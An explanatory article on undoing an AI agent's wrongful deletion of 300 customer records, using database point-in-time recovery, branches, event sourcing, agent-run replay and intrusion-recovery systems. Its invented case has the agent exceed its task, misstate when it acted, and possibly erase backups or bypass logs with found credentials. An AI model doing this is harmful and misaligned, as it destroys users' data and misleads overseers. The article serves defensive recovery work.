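| Copy | 40 merges | 300 customers | Orders placed since 14:07 |
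|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 snapshot | No | Yes | 0 |
| 15:00 snapshot | Yes | No | About 115 |
| Live database at 15:30 | Yes | No | 180 |

The newest snapshot, from 15:00, is the wrong one to restore because the agent had deleted the customer records before the software took it. The staff know this only because they have a reliable time for the deletion. The agent's report would have given them no reason to avoid it.

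The 14:00 snapshot was seven minutes old when the deletion happened, and at worst it would have been an hour old. The staff discovered the deletion 83 minutes later. If they need another two hours to read the logs and agree on a plan, they start the restore at 17:30, when the snapshot is three and a half hours old. A company that kept only its three latest hourly snapshots would have discarded it at 17:00. Keeping hourly snapshots for a day or two would cost little, and the staff should also suspend the automatic clean-up as soon as they suspect damage.

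The staff can restore the 300 customers from the 14:00 snapshot. But no snapshot holds the database as it was at 14:06, after the merges and before the deletion. To recover that version, they would have to replay the changes made after 14:00.

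## Restoring a database to a chosen moment

Most databases already keep the list of changes that such a replay needs. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, this list is the write-ahead log. Before PostgreSQL alters a data file, it writes a description of the change to the log and makes sure the description has reached permanent storage. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* presents this order as the central idea of the method.

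The log exists mainly to protect against crashes. If the power fails while the server is updating its files, the server reads the log at the next start and redoes whatever is missing. Point-in-time recovery applies the same procedure to a much older copy of the data files. Someone with a copy from midnight and every log entry since can apply the entries in order, stop at 14:07:00, and get the database as it was at that moment.

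### The restore, step by step

A company has to set up a base backup and a log archive before anything goes wrong. The base backup is a copy of the data files, which the server can make while the database is in use. Files may change during copying, leaving a mix of older and newer data, but replaying the log corrects this. An export like those made by PostgreSQL's pg_dump can't serve as the base backup because it lacks information the replay needs. If the nightly export in the company's second account is of this type, it can restore last night's data but nothing later.

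The archive is necessary because the server soon reuses its log files. PostgreSQL writes the log in segments of normally 16 MB, and an administrator supplies a command that copies each full segment to other storage. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* then sets out the restore, which comes down to these steps:

1. Stop the server and copy its data directory to a safe place. If there isn't enough room, save at least the log directory, which may hold segments that never reached the archive.
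2. Empty the data directory and load a base backup that finished before the chosen moment.
3. Put the saved, unarchived segments into the log directory.
4. Enter the command that fetches segments from the archive, and the recovery target, which is the point where the replay must stop. Keep ordinary users out for now.
5. Start the server, which fetches the segments in order and applies them.
6. When the replay reaches the target, it pauses by default. Query the data to see whether this is the right moment.
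7. If it is, let the recovery finish and readmit the users.

The replay only runs forward, so if the staff find at step 6 that they stopped too late, they have to load the base backup again. If they stopped too early, they can set a later target and continue. It is therefore sensible to try the earlier of two plausible targets first.

Finishing the recovery splits the database's history. The old history includes the agent's deletion of 300 customers and the 180 orders placed by other users, and the new one includes neither. PostgreSQL gives each history a timeline number and puts it in the names of the log segments so that new segments never overwrite old ones. Staff who restored the live database to 14:07:00 and then needed the orders could restore a second copy elsewhere, follow the old timeline to 15:30, and read the orders there. They would have to specify the old timeline, since recovery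 follows the latest one by default. Fercot (2023) warns in *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* that file names give the timeline in hexadecimal but the setting reads a plain number as decimal, so entering 11 selects the file ending in 0B.

### Choosing the target without asking the agent

PostgreSQL accepts several kinds of recovery target, including a time, a position in the log, a marker created beforehand, and a transaction number. A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all, and the changes take effect when the transaction commits.

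Fercot, a backup specialist at the database company EDB, shows that pg_waldump can identify the transaction number to use as a recovery target, although PostgreSQL's documentation advises against transaction numbers on the grounds that no tool identifies the right one accurately. The program comes with PostgreSQL and prints the log in readable form. In a test database, Fercot deletes every row of a table, looks up the table's internal number, and filters the log for entries that affect that table. The deletions all belong to transaction 176701. Filtering on that number gives the commit time, 14:29:05.708534 UTC, and the entries also show the log position just before the first deletion. The transaction number, the commit time or the log position can serve as the target.

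By default, PostgreSQL stops replaying just after the target, so a restore to transaction 176701 would repeat the deletion. Turning off the "inclusive" setting makes the replay stop just before the target. PostgreSQL numbers transactions when they start, but they may commit in a different order. A restore to just before 176701 therefore keeps any higher-numbered transaction that committed earlier.

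The write-ahead log entries that Fercot prints identify a deleted row by its place in a file, not by the customer's name, and don't record which account deleted it. The database's audit log can supply the account and the command if the company has switched it on. In the invented case, filtering the write-ahead log for the customer table would turn up 340 deleted rows, made up of the 300 wrongly deleted customers and the 40 duplicates removed by the merges. The audit log would show which transaction was the merge and which was the wrong deletion. If the agent had deleted the customers in 300 separate transactions, the recovery target would have to come before the first of them.

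According to PostgreSQL's documentation, only the user who installed the server can run *pg_waldump*, and it can give wrong results while the server is running. Staff should therefore run it on archived write-ahead log segments.

Suppose the log shows that the deletion committed at 14:07:20. The staff ask the agent anyway, and it answers that it removed some records "around 14:09", which is when it sent the emails. They restore the live database to 14:08:59. The restore finishes without an error, but the 300 customers are still missing because the replay deleted them again, and all but about four of the 180 orders are gone too. Choosing a time that is too early does less harm, since a restore to 14:04 would return the customers and undo the merges.

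A language model has no clock, so any time it gives comes from text in the conversation or is a guess. The run record is more reliable, but it shows when the harness sent the call or received the reply, and a long deletion may commit some time after the call. Either time is useful only for deciding where to start reading the log.

Leaving out the time zone can also shift the target. If an office in Berlin enters 14:07 in summer without a zone and the server uses UTC, the target is two hours later than intended. If the restore runs at 15:30 Berlin time, that moment has not arrived yet. Current versions of PostgreSQL shut down with an error when the log ends before the target, but Fercot notes that versions before 13 opened the database at the end of the log, with all the damage included. An office in New York making the same mistake would get a database from several hours too early. PostgreSQL's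 documentation recommends writing the offset from UTC or the full name of the time zone.

### Restoring in place or to a side copy

With the target at 14:07:00, the company can overwrite the live database or build the old state on a separate machine and copy only the missing rows back:

| Method | 40 merges | 300 customers | 180 later orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the 14:00 snapshot in place | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
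| Restore in place to 14:07:00 | Kept | Recovered | Lost |
| Restore a side copy to 14:07:00 and move the missing rows | Kept | Recovered | Kept |

Only the side copy can give the company the state it wants, and it lets the live database keep running. A restore in place interrupts everyone, and in PostgreSQL it covers every database on the server, so an unrelated program on the same server would also lose that afternoon's changes. Restoring in place makes sense when the damage is widespread and little else has changed since, as in the Replit incident.

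The exact moment matters for a side copy too. If the staff compared the live customer table with the 14:00 snapshot, they would find 340 missing customers, and copying them all back would also restore the 40 duplicates. The copy from 14:07:00 already contains the merges, so a comparison with it would show the other 300 without the duplicates. The list may also include a customer who asked the company at 15:00 to erase their data, so the staff should check it against the deletion itself before copying anything.

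The restored customers need their original numbers, or other tables will no longer point to them. If the database automatically deleted each customer's addresses and past orders too, the staff have to restore the customers first and then those dependent rows. Someone who found their account gone may have signed up again with the same email address, and the database may then reject the old row. Some of the 180 orders may also depend on the damage, and identifying them takes a separate analysis.

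Hosting companies have mostly decided for their customers whether to restore in place or to a new database. According to Neon's *Which Postgres tools support point-in-time recovery for production databases?*, Amazon's RDS and Aurora always restore to a new database. Supabase restores in place, and its customers can't use the project during the restore, which takes longer for larger databases, according to Supabase's *Database Backups*.

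### Opening an old moment as a branch

An ordinary side copy needs a second machine and enough time to load the whole backup. Replit's supplier Neon avoids both. Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, explain that Neon stores every change as a difference from the earlier state. To show the database as it was at a past moment, Neon creates a branch, a separate database that starts from that point in the stored history. A branch works like a copy-on-write snapshot, except that someone can create it after the moment has passed.

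*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how Replit uses such branches for previews. When a user previews a checkpoint from three days ago, Neon opens a branch at the checkpoint's timestamp and Replit runs the old version of the app on it. The user can click around and even change data without affecting the live database. If the user rolls back, the branch replaces the current database.

Branches let the staff find the time of the deletion without any log. Neon can run read-only queries against a past moment, so the staff can pick one missing customer and check whether that customer existed at 14:45. If not, they next check halfway between 14:00 and 14:45. Each query halves the interval, so 13 queries narrow the 90 minutes between 14:00 and 15:30 to less than a second. The staff could then open one branch just before the deletion committed and another just after it. The difference between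 the two is what that transaction removed, including any dependent rows that the database deleted automatically.

Checkpoints alone would not have been enough. In Landgraf and Soto's demonstration, the platform takes a snapshot after each user prompt. In the invented case, a single prompt led to both the merges and the deletion, so the last checkpoint before the deletion would also predate the merges, and the next would lack the deleted customers.

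Neon can also restore a branch in place, which takes a few seconds. Neon's *Instant restore* stresses that this overwrites every database on the branch and merges nothing. If the app uses Neon's own login system, the login data also returns to the earlier moment, so users who registered during the afternoon would lose their accounts. The restore doesn't change uploaded files in Neon's object storage. Neon automatically keeps the state from before the restore as a backup branch, so the 180 orders would still exist there.

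If the staff repair the data in a side branch and then restore the live branch from it, the live branch becomes a child of the side branch, and Neon doesn't offer snapshots or backup schedules for child branches. They can avoid this by copying the missing rows into the live branch instead. Databricks is more cautious in its Lakebase service, where a restore always creates a new branch and leaves the original running.

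### How far back each service can go

In November 2026, the limits were as follows:

| Service | Furthest restore | Where the restored data go |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, Free plan | 6 hours, or 1 GB of changes | Same branch, with a backup branch |
| Neon, Launch plan | 7 days | Same branch, with a backup branch |
| Neon, Scale plan | 30 days | Same branch, with a backup branch |
| Supabase | 28 days | Same project |
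| Amazon RDS | 35 days | New database |
| Amazon Aurora | 35 days | New database cluster |

These are maximums, and the actual setting may be far lower. Neon's *History window* lists a default of one day on both paid plans and suggests seven days for live systems. A customer on the default setting who noticed a Friday deletion on Monday could no longer undo it this way, and raising the limit then would presumably not restore log records that Neon had already removed.

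A company that runs its own PostgreSQL server can keep the log for as long as it has space. To restore the database to a chosen moment, it needs a base backup from before that moment and every log segment from the start of that backup up to the moment. If it deletes its oldest base backup, it can no longer restore to any moment before the next one.

### Gaps, deleted archives and slow replay

Replay stops at the first missing segment. Fercot demonstrates this with a base backup that needs segments 5E to 64 to become consistent. Without segment 62, the server stops with a fatal error and the backup is useless, even though every later segment survives. Recovery then requires an earlier target or a base backup taken after the gap, but the later backup doesn't help if the damage happened before it was taken.

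The archive can develop gaps without anyone noticing. PostgreSQL treats a segment as safely archived once the archive command reports success, then deletes or reuses its own copy. A faulty command that always reports success would leave an empty archive and no error message. If the command reports failure, the server keeps the segments and tries again, but a long failure can fill the disk and shut the database down.

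The newest changes may also be missing from the archive. PostgreSQL archives only finished segments, and a quiet database can take hours to fill one. PostgreSQL's documentation describes forcing a new segment about every minute as reasonable. AWS uploads the logs of RDS databases every five minutes. Delays this short wouldn't affect a restore to 14:07 that starts at 15:30, but if the whole server is lost, they limit how recent a state can be recovered.

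An agent may be able to remove the history as well as the data. The archive command runs under the same user account as the PostgreSQL server, so an agent with a shell under that account could replace the command, or empty the archive if the account has deletion rights over it. On Neon, a single API request can set the history window to zero for all branches, which disables restores. Most backup branches can also be deleted. Amazon RDS lets customers turn off automated backups by setting the retention period to zero days, but Aurora doesn't. Railway now offers point-in-time recovery and automatically creates the archive's storage. Its customers should find out whether a token like the one in the PocketOS case could delete that storage too.

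Even an intact archive may take a long time to replay. The recovery time is roughly

C + L / s

where C is the time needed to load the base backup, L is the number of hours of log to replay, and s is how many hours of log the server can replay in one hour. Suppose s is 10 and the deletion happened on a Friday. With a base backup from midnight on Sunday morning, the server has to replay about 134 hours of log, which takes 13.4 hours. With one from midnight on Friday morning, it replays about 14 hours of log in 1.4 hours. More frequent base backups are therefore the main remedy, and recent versions of PostgreSQL make them cheaper by copying only the blocks that changed since an earlier backup. Those backups depend on the earlier ones, so losing one can make several others useless.

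A replica is a second server that continuously applies the same log. It repeats the deletion almost immediately, according to the documentation of Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, so it can't replace an archive. A replica set to run behind can help, but only until the delay has passed. If it ran four hours behind, the staff would have until 18:07 to stop it and copy out the customer records, and they would need to replay hardly any of the log.

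### Harm noticed weeks later

If orders kept arriving day and night at the rate in the invented case, a restore in place would discard roughly 22,000 more for every week of delay. Staff could still recover the 300 customers from a side copy, because nobody could have edited the deleted rows in the meantime. If the agent had changed the customers' details instead of deleting them, staff would also have to separate its changes from weeks of legitimate edits to the same rows.

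None of the services in the table can restore a database to a moment more than 35 days ago. AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, can't move its continuous backups to cheaper long-term storage, because that storage has a 90-day minimum and AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)* gives 35 days as the maximum for continuous backups. A company can keep monthly snapshots for longer, but without the log it can only return to the moments when it took them.

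## Event sourcing: rebuilding state from recorded changes

An ordinary database stores the current value of each record, and most services keep its log of changes for only a few weeks. An application can instead keep every change for as long as the data, and compute the current values from those changes. In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler (2005) describes this pattern and notes that a bank account already works this way. The balance is the result of all the deposits and withdrawals, and the bank corrects a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

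Each stored change is called an event. The application computes its state by applying the events in order:

Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is event number n, Sₙ is the state after it, and "apply" is the code that works out what the event changes. S₀ is the empty state before any events. Anyone with the code and the full list of events can discard the current state and rebuild it, or stop partway through the list to see an earlier state.

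### Commands and events

A command is a request, such as "delete these 300 customers". An event is a record of something that has happened, such as "300 customers deleted". When a service receives a command, it checks the command against the current state and its own rules. It then either returns an error or adds an event to the log, and that event determines the new state.

An agent's tool calls are commands, which the service may refuse. The service has to write the events, because the agent has only its own requests and the replies it received. Suppose an agent asks to delete 300 customers and the service refuses to delete 20 of them because they have unpaid invoices. If the agent wrote the events, it might record 300 deletions when there were 280, and anyone rebuilding state from that log would be relying on the agent's account.

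When the service writes the events, the log is also more complete than an ordinary one. A harness can fail to log a deletion that the database carries out, but an event-sourced service computes its state from the events, so a deletion without an event never takes effect. This holds only if every change to the data goes through an event, which Fowler treats as the key to the pattern.

### The afternoon as a ledger

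Suppose the company in the invented case had built its customer system this way and had 5,000 records at 14:00. Each merge removes one duplicate. The table groups the events, but the log would have a separate entry for each merge, deletion, email and order.

| Recorded at | Event | Customers afterwards | Orders since 14:07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | 40 duplicates merged | 4,960 | 0 |
| 14:07 | 300 customers deleted | 4,660 | 0 |
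| 14:09 | 25 emails sent | 4,660 | About 4 |
| By 15:30 | Further orders placed | 4,660 | 180 |
| 16:30 | 300 customers restored | 4,960 | 180 |

The staff leave the deletion in the log. For each of the 300 customers, they apply that customer's own events, such as the registration and any changes of address, up to just before the deletion. This gives them the customer's latest details without a backup. They then add an event to the log that restores the customer with those details. The resulting state includes the 40 merges, the 300 customers and the 180 orders.

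Reversing an event directly is quicker than rebuilding from earlier events, but staff can do it only if the event contains enough information. In Fowler's example, subtracting $10 reverses "add $10 to Martin's account", but "set Martin's account to $110" can't be reversed this way because it doesn't record the earlier balance. Staff could also leave out the deletion and re-run everything after it, provided they know which later events depended on it.

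To find the state as known at 14:06, the staff apply only the events recorded by then, which gives 4,960 customers. The actual number may have been different, because some events are recorded late. Suppose an employee at 17:00 enters a customer who had registered on paper at 13:50. The company actually had 4,961 customers at 14:06, although its system showed 4,960. Fowler's sample code therefore stores both the time each event occurred and the time the system recorded it. Someone judging the agent's decisions needs the state as known when the agent made them, since the agent could not have seen the paper form.

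### What an event log adds to the database's own log

A database's change log describes altered rows, while an event log can name the business operation that altered them. An inquiry into the invented case could use both:

| What happened | Database change log | Event log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merged 40 duplicates | 40 rows updated and 40 deleted | 40 merges, each naming both records |
| The agent deleted 300 customers | 300 rows deleted | 300 deletions requested by the agent's account |
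| Someone edited a row directly | One row updated | Nothing |

With the event log, nobody has to infer from the transactions which of the 340 deleted rows belonged to the merges. The change log is better for finding changes that bypassed the application.

An event's name shows which operation the service performed, not whether it was appropriate. If the agent had used the merge command to combine 300 customers with unrelated ones, the event log would contain 340 merges and no deletions. Some services let the caller give a reason for a command. If an agent enters "removing duplicates", the service should store this as the agent's statement, because it can't confirm it.

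### Replaying a run without asking the model again

Rebuilding the customer data doesn't involve a language model, because "apply" is ordinary code. Replaying the agent's run is harder. An investigator might do this to see what information the agent had at 14:07, or to test whether a new safeguard would have stopped the deletion. But if the replay resends the prompts to the model, the model may answer differently and never request the deletion.

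A dependable replay has to reuse the outputs recorded during the original run, because running the model again may produce different ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result, and the calculation can change with the number of requests the provider processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did repeat its output exactly, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee repetition on either a remote service or a local one.

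Fowler describes a similar problem with exchange rates. If an application processes an event on 5 December and replays it on 20 December, the replay needs the rate from 5 December. His solution is a gateway, which is code between the application and an outside service that saves each response and returns it during a replay. A harness can save and return a model's replies in the same way.

The gateway also has to block outgoing messages during a replay. Otherwise, rebuilding the afternoon's state would send the 25 customers a second email. Some calls need both precautions. For example, a delivery order changes the courier's system and returns a delivery date, so the gateway has to block the order and supply the recorded date.

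*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful replay:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and its settings are the same as before.
2. The harness's own steps always give the same result from the same inputs.
3. The record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded answer.

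Without the last check, an agent whose code had changed might ask a new question and receive the answer to an old one.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded answers to test safeguards. Its software records each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay an incident, taking some steps from the record and running new code for others. In the invented case, the developer could replay the model's recorded request to delete 300 customers and run a new version of the delete tool that refuses large deletions. Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including the deletion of a live file and an email to too many people. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the safeguard.

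Recording took a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per step. But Chawla and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, safeguards and tests together, so their results show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how many real faults it would catch. Each recording also tests only one input. When Chawla and Koul introduced 192 small faults into the safeguards, no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of them. Developers also have to mark each step to be recorded. An unmarked step runs for real during a replay, so an overlooked call to the mail service could send the emails again.

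People also need to tell a replay from the original run. *NovaFabric* stores each replay as a new record linked to its source. It also offers several kinds of replay with different guarantees. According to its description, read-only inspection works on every record, while another mode reruns the original command with the recorded model and tool results.

### Who writes the log in agent systems

Several systems from 2026 apply event sourcing to agents. Meta's LogAct, which Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe, divides the harness into components that communicate through a shared log:

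| Component | What it does | What it writes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Calls the model | The model's output and the proposed action |
| Voters | Check the proposed action | Votes |
| Decider | Counts the votes | A commit or an abort |
| Executor | Carries out committed actions | The result |

Each component can write only the entry types it has permission for, so the executor can't forge an approval. In the invented case, the log would contain the proposed deletion and its approval before the database changed. If the executor then crashed, the staff would see that the deletion had no recorded result and know to investigate it.

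The proposed action is a command. The result is the closest thing to an event, but the executor, not the database, writes it, and the executor runs code that the model produced. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that such code could alter the executor so that it misreports everything it does afterwards. They suggest that comparing the log with the environment could reveal this, which again requires evidence from outside the harness. In their experiments, the driver also ran alongside the executor, so the separation was weaker than the design allows.

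After a crash, the driver can rebuild the conversation exactly because the log contains the model's outputs. The executor does not replay its actions, since repeating them might delete or send something twice. Instead, a model reads the log, examines the environment and proposes a repair. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on an agent that was computing a fingerprint for each of 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 folders because it was too slow. A recovery agent counted the finished lines in the output file, worked out why the code was slow and processed the remaining 816 in 0.36 seconds, after about 31 seconds of preparation.

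The speed came from better code, but the experiment shows that a log can help an agent resume without repeating work. It was a favourable case because the output file showed exactly which folders were done, whereas a table missing 300 customers doesn't show which ones are gone. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that this kind of recovery restores a clean state. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, rates LogAct's support for rollback as partial.

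The logs took up little space. A 30-second task produced about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the harness's standing instructions to the model. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, the voters cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%, but tasks took 82% longer and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 78.4%. Balakrishnan and colleagues had derived the voting rules from that model's behaviour on the same test, so the rules would probably do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

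*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which computes an agent's entire working state from its log. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, writes the events. It stores each model reply under a fingerprint of the full request, so a replay can find the reply without calling the model. In strict mode, the replay compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. The default mode makes a new model call if someone has edited the prompt. An investigator should use strict mode, because the default could mix new replies with the original ones.

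Nakajima's example run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and produced an identical log each time. It used only prepared responses, so it demonstrates the replay mechanism without testing it on a live service. ActiveGraph stores a tool's response under the tool's name and arguments, which may also cause problems when data changes. Two identical requests to count the customers, at 14:04 and 14:08, would share an entry, although the correct answers are 5,000 and 4,660. Chronicle avoids this by numbering repeated calls.

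In *L3M* (2026), a single process called the sequencer writes the whole log. Users, tools and models send it signals, and it determines what to record and what the agent should do next. A single writer gives the events a clear order. But *L3M* notes that the log recovers the conversation. In the invented case, that would not recover the customers.

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a system for software projects that has the clearest separation of commands from events, at least on paper. Agents may only suggest changes, and must do so in a fixed format. A program called the orchestrator checks each suggestion, writes the files and records the events. It also recomputes the project's state from the log and compares a fingerprint of the result with the stored fingerprint. The format and checks add an estimated 200 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to each model call.

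The two case studies are less convincing. In the first, coding agents simulated the orchestrator, so it is unclear whether separate software wrote the log. In the second, four models worked on a dashboard for a clinic for about 15 hours and produced 86 events totaling about 15 KB. The log was small partly because it no longer included file writes, on the grounds that a reader could infer them when a task was marked complete. A completion entry contains the agent's name and a result such as "Rules documented: true", which is little better than the agent's own report. The fingerprint covers the task list and the names of the tasks' files but not their contents, so the check would pass even if a file were empty.

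In all of these systems, software on the agent's side writes the log, so the log is a well-organised run record. The company would still need the service that manages customer records to write its own event as the authoritative record that 300 customers were gone.

### What permanent events cost

Event sourcing is a way of building an application, and Fowler warns that some of its benefits are very hard to add later. A company that adopts it today can rebuild state only from changes made from now on. Many programmers also find it awkward to express every change as an event.

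The events have to remain readable for years while the software changes. If the company splits its "name" field into first and last names in 2028, the new code must still understand events from 2026. Developers can convert old events each time the application reads them, which slows the application down as the conversions accumulate. They can also write a converted copy of the whole log, but the events in the copy will have new fingerprints, so the company should keep the original log if it has chained or anchored it.

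Changing the code can also change the rebuilt state. If programmers fix a fault in "apply" and rebuild the state as of 14:06, they get what the system should have shown then, which may differ from what it did show. This is useful for repairing data but misleading in an inquiry into what the agent saw. Investigators need the version of the code that was running that day or a copy of the state stored at the time. Changes in business rules cause similar trouble. In Fowler's example, a charge rises from $10 to $15 on 18 November, and the code has to keep applying the $10 charge to earlier events.

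The log keeps growing. At the rate in the invented case, orders alone would add about 1.1 million events a year. If the service can apply 10,000 events a second, a full rebuild takes about two minutes after one year and 19 minutes after ten. Most applications avoid full rebuilds by periodically saving a snapshot of the state and applying only the events since then. With a snapshot every night, the company would have to apply at most about 3,100 orders, which takes a third of a second. However, a snapshot made by faulty code carries the fault forward, so an occasional rebuild from the first event is still worthwhile. ActiveGraph does not yet offer snapshots and has to replay a run of a million events in full.

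Permanent events conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. The company could keep names and addresses in a separate store and put only customer numbers in the events. But then the events alone could no longer restore the 300 customers' records, so the company would also need protected backups of the separate store.

Many event-sourced applications answer queries from a separate database that they update shortly after recording each event. An agent that deletes a customer's record and immediately checks the result may find the record still there. It might then report a failure or send the command again. The service can return a reference to the event the command produced, so the agent can wait until the query database reflects that event.

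The most serious weakness for recovery is that a write can bypass the event log. Suppose the agent had found a password for the query database and deleted the 300 customers there directly. The log would contain no deletion, but the staff could rebuild the state from the events and compare it with the live database. The rebuilt copy would have 4,960 customers and the live one 4,660, so the staff would discover the bypass and could restore the missing records from the copy. However, the rebuild would discard any legitimate correction that an employee had made directly in the database. If the agent could write to the event log, it could add false events that the rebuild would apply along with the real ones, so its credentials should allow it only to send commands.

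## Working out the damage and repairing only that

Restoring everything to an earlier moment also erases the legitimate work done since then. Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) measured this loss in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*. They staged four attacks and two administrators' mistakes on a Linux server while simulated users kept working. In one attack, an intruder deleted transactions from a database, and a correct repair took three changes to files. Returning the server to a snapshot from just before the attack would have undone 814 legitimate changes if staff acted a day later, and 2,557 if they acted after a week.

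A selective repair reverses only the harmful action and its consequences. Staff therefore have to establish what the agent did, and then which later work depended on it.

### Building one timeline

Taser starts from a detection point, whatever first drew attention, such as a strange file. It reads its log backwards from there to find possible sources, and an administrator picks the real ones. It then reads forwards from those sources to find everything they affected. People investigating an agent can work in the same two directions, but they usually have to combine several logs.

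In the invented case, the detection point is a missing customer at 15:30. The database's log leads back to the deletion at 14:07 and to the agent's account. The staff then list everything else that account did, in the database and in the mail service, and compare copies of the data to check the entries. They also find that six of the deleted customers have since registered again:

| Time | Event | Main evidence | Cross-check |
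|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Agent merges 40 duplicates | Database log | Copies from 14:00 and 14:07:00 differ by these merges |
| 14:07 | Agent deletes 300 customers | Database log | Copies from either side of the deletion differ by 300 customers |
| 14:09 | Agent emails 25 customers | Mail service's log | Run record |
| 14:07 to 15:30 | Users place 180 orders | Database log | New rows in the live database |
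| 14:20 to 15:25 | Six deleted customers register again | Database log | New accounts with old email addresses |

Logs and copies can each reveal changes that the other misses. Comparing two copies reveals a changed row even if nobody logged the change, but it shows only the net result. If the agent changed a customer's discount at 14:06 and restored it at 14:08, copies from 14:05 and 14:10 would match. Only a log would reveal that an order placed between the two changes had the wrong price.

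The services' clocks may also disagree. If the mail service's clock ran three minutes slow, the emails would appear to precede the deletion, and someone might wrongly rule out a connection. An event recorded in both the mail log and another log shows how far apart their clocks are.

The agent's report again serves only as a lead, and no line of the timeline rests on it alone.

### Following the damage forward

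Dependency tracking finds the later work that a harmful action may have spoiled. The tracker first marks the data the action wrote. Then, working forward to the present, it treats any program that reads marked data as suspect and marks everything that program writes afterward.

Deletions are awkward to track because they leave nothing to read. When the six customers registered again, the sign-up form searched for an account with the same email address, found none because of the deletion, and created a new one. Suppose these customers then placed seven of the 180 orders, and that every order looks up its buyer in the customer table. The number of suspects depends on what the tracker counts as reading damaged data:

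| What counts as reading damaged data | Suspect orders | Suspect sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of the customer table | 180 | 6 |
| Reading a row the agent changed | 0 | 0 |
| Reading such a row, or searching for one and finding nothing | 7 | 6 |

The broadest rule flags 173 orders unrelated to the deletion, and the narrowest misses all the sign-ups. Even the last rule would miss a sales report that counted the customers at 15:00 and came out about 300 short, because the count did find rows. No tracker would detect that an employee read that report and then cancelled a print run of catalogues.

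Tracking also can't determine where the harm began. If the staff marked everything the agent did from 14:00 as suspect, they would include the 40 correct merges. Somebody has to judge the merges and the deletion separately.

### Strict and lenient tracking in Taser

Taser records the system calls that affect files, processes and network connections, and sends this log to a separate machine. Goel and colleagues tried several tracking rules on it. Under the strictest one they tested, a program becomes suspect if it reads a marked file's contents, name or permissions. The most lenient ignores all such reads, and spreads suspicion mainly when a suspect program starts another program or writes a file, or when someone runs a marked file. These are the results when recovery began one day after each incident:

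| Incident | Changes a correct repair needs | Strict: wrongly undone | Strict: missed | Lenient: wrongly undone | Lenient: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder stores illegal pictures | 507 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder deletes a developer's files | 739 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Students alter a grades file | 167 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder deletes database transactions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
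| Administrator sets a weak password | 39 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule worked well only with a hand-made list of files to ignore. In the first incident, the intruder edited the password file, which every later login reads, so the rule at first treated all those logins as suspect. Ignoring that file solved the problem. When recovery began a week later, a rule of medium strictness missed two pictures from the intruder's second visit.

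Goel and colleagues recommend running several rules and comparing the results. Changes that every rule flags are probably harmful, and a person can review the few that only some rules flag. The analysis took about five minutes for a day-old incident and about an hour for a week-old one.

Taser's repair is less useful for a customer database. It restores each damaged file from a snapshot and replays the legitimate changes made before the first harmful one, but it can't merge later changes. In the database attack, it returned the table's files to their state before the intruder's deletion and could not recover what legitimate users wrote to them afterwards. In the invented case, it might lose the six sign-ups in the same way.

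### Rerunning only what the damage changed

Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), replaces some of this guesswork with a test. It records the system calls on one Linux machine and periodically saves a checkpoint of the files. A repair works as follows:

1. An administrator identifies the harmful action.
2. Retro returns the files that the action changed to an earlier checkpoint and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
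3. It finds later actions that used those files, and compares their repaired inputs with the original ones.
4. If an action's inputs are the same, Retro leaves it alone. If they differ, Retro reruns the action and checks whatever depends on the new result.

The same test would settle the hard cases above. Repeating the 15:00 customer count on the repaired data gives a different number, so the sales report is wrong. Repeating the lookup for an ordinary order finds the same buyer, so the order is sound.

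The comparison in step 3 greatly reduces the repair work. After an intruder changed a password, Retro repaired one process and four files. Without the comparison, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

Retro repaired all six of Taser's incidents and four further attacks without missing damage or undoing legitimate work. Six of the ten repairs needed no human help. Two others required the administrator to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and the last two required people to redo some work by hand. One of these last two involved a tampered login program, and Kim and colleagues concede that redoing every affected session would be impractical on a real system.

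*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which applies the same approach to web applications and their databases. Warp divides each table by the columns that queries commonly search, so a change to one user's rows doesn't make everyone's work suspect. It also keeps old versions of rows so people can keep using the application during a repair. In tests on the wiki software MediaWiki, Warp recovered from six attacks, some of which exploited an administrator's mistake.

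For such mistakes, the administrator only has to point out the request that caused the trouble, according to *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013). In the invented case, that request would be the 14:07 deletion, provided the agent made it through the web application.

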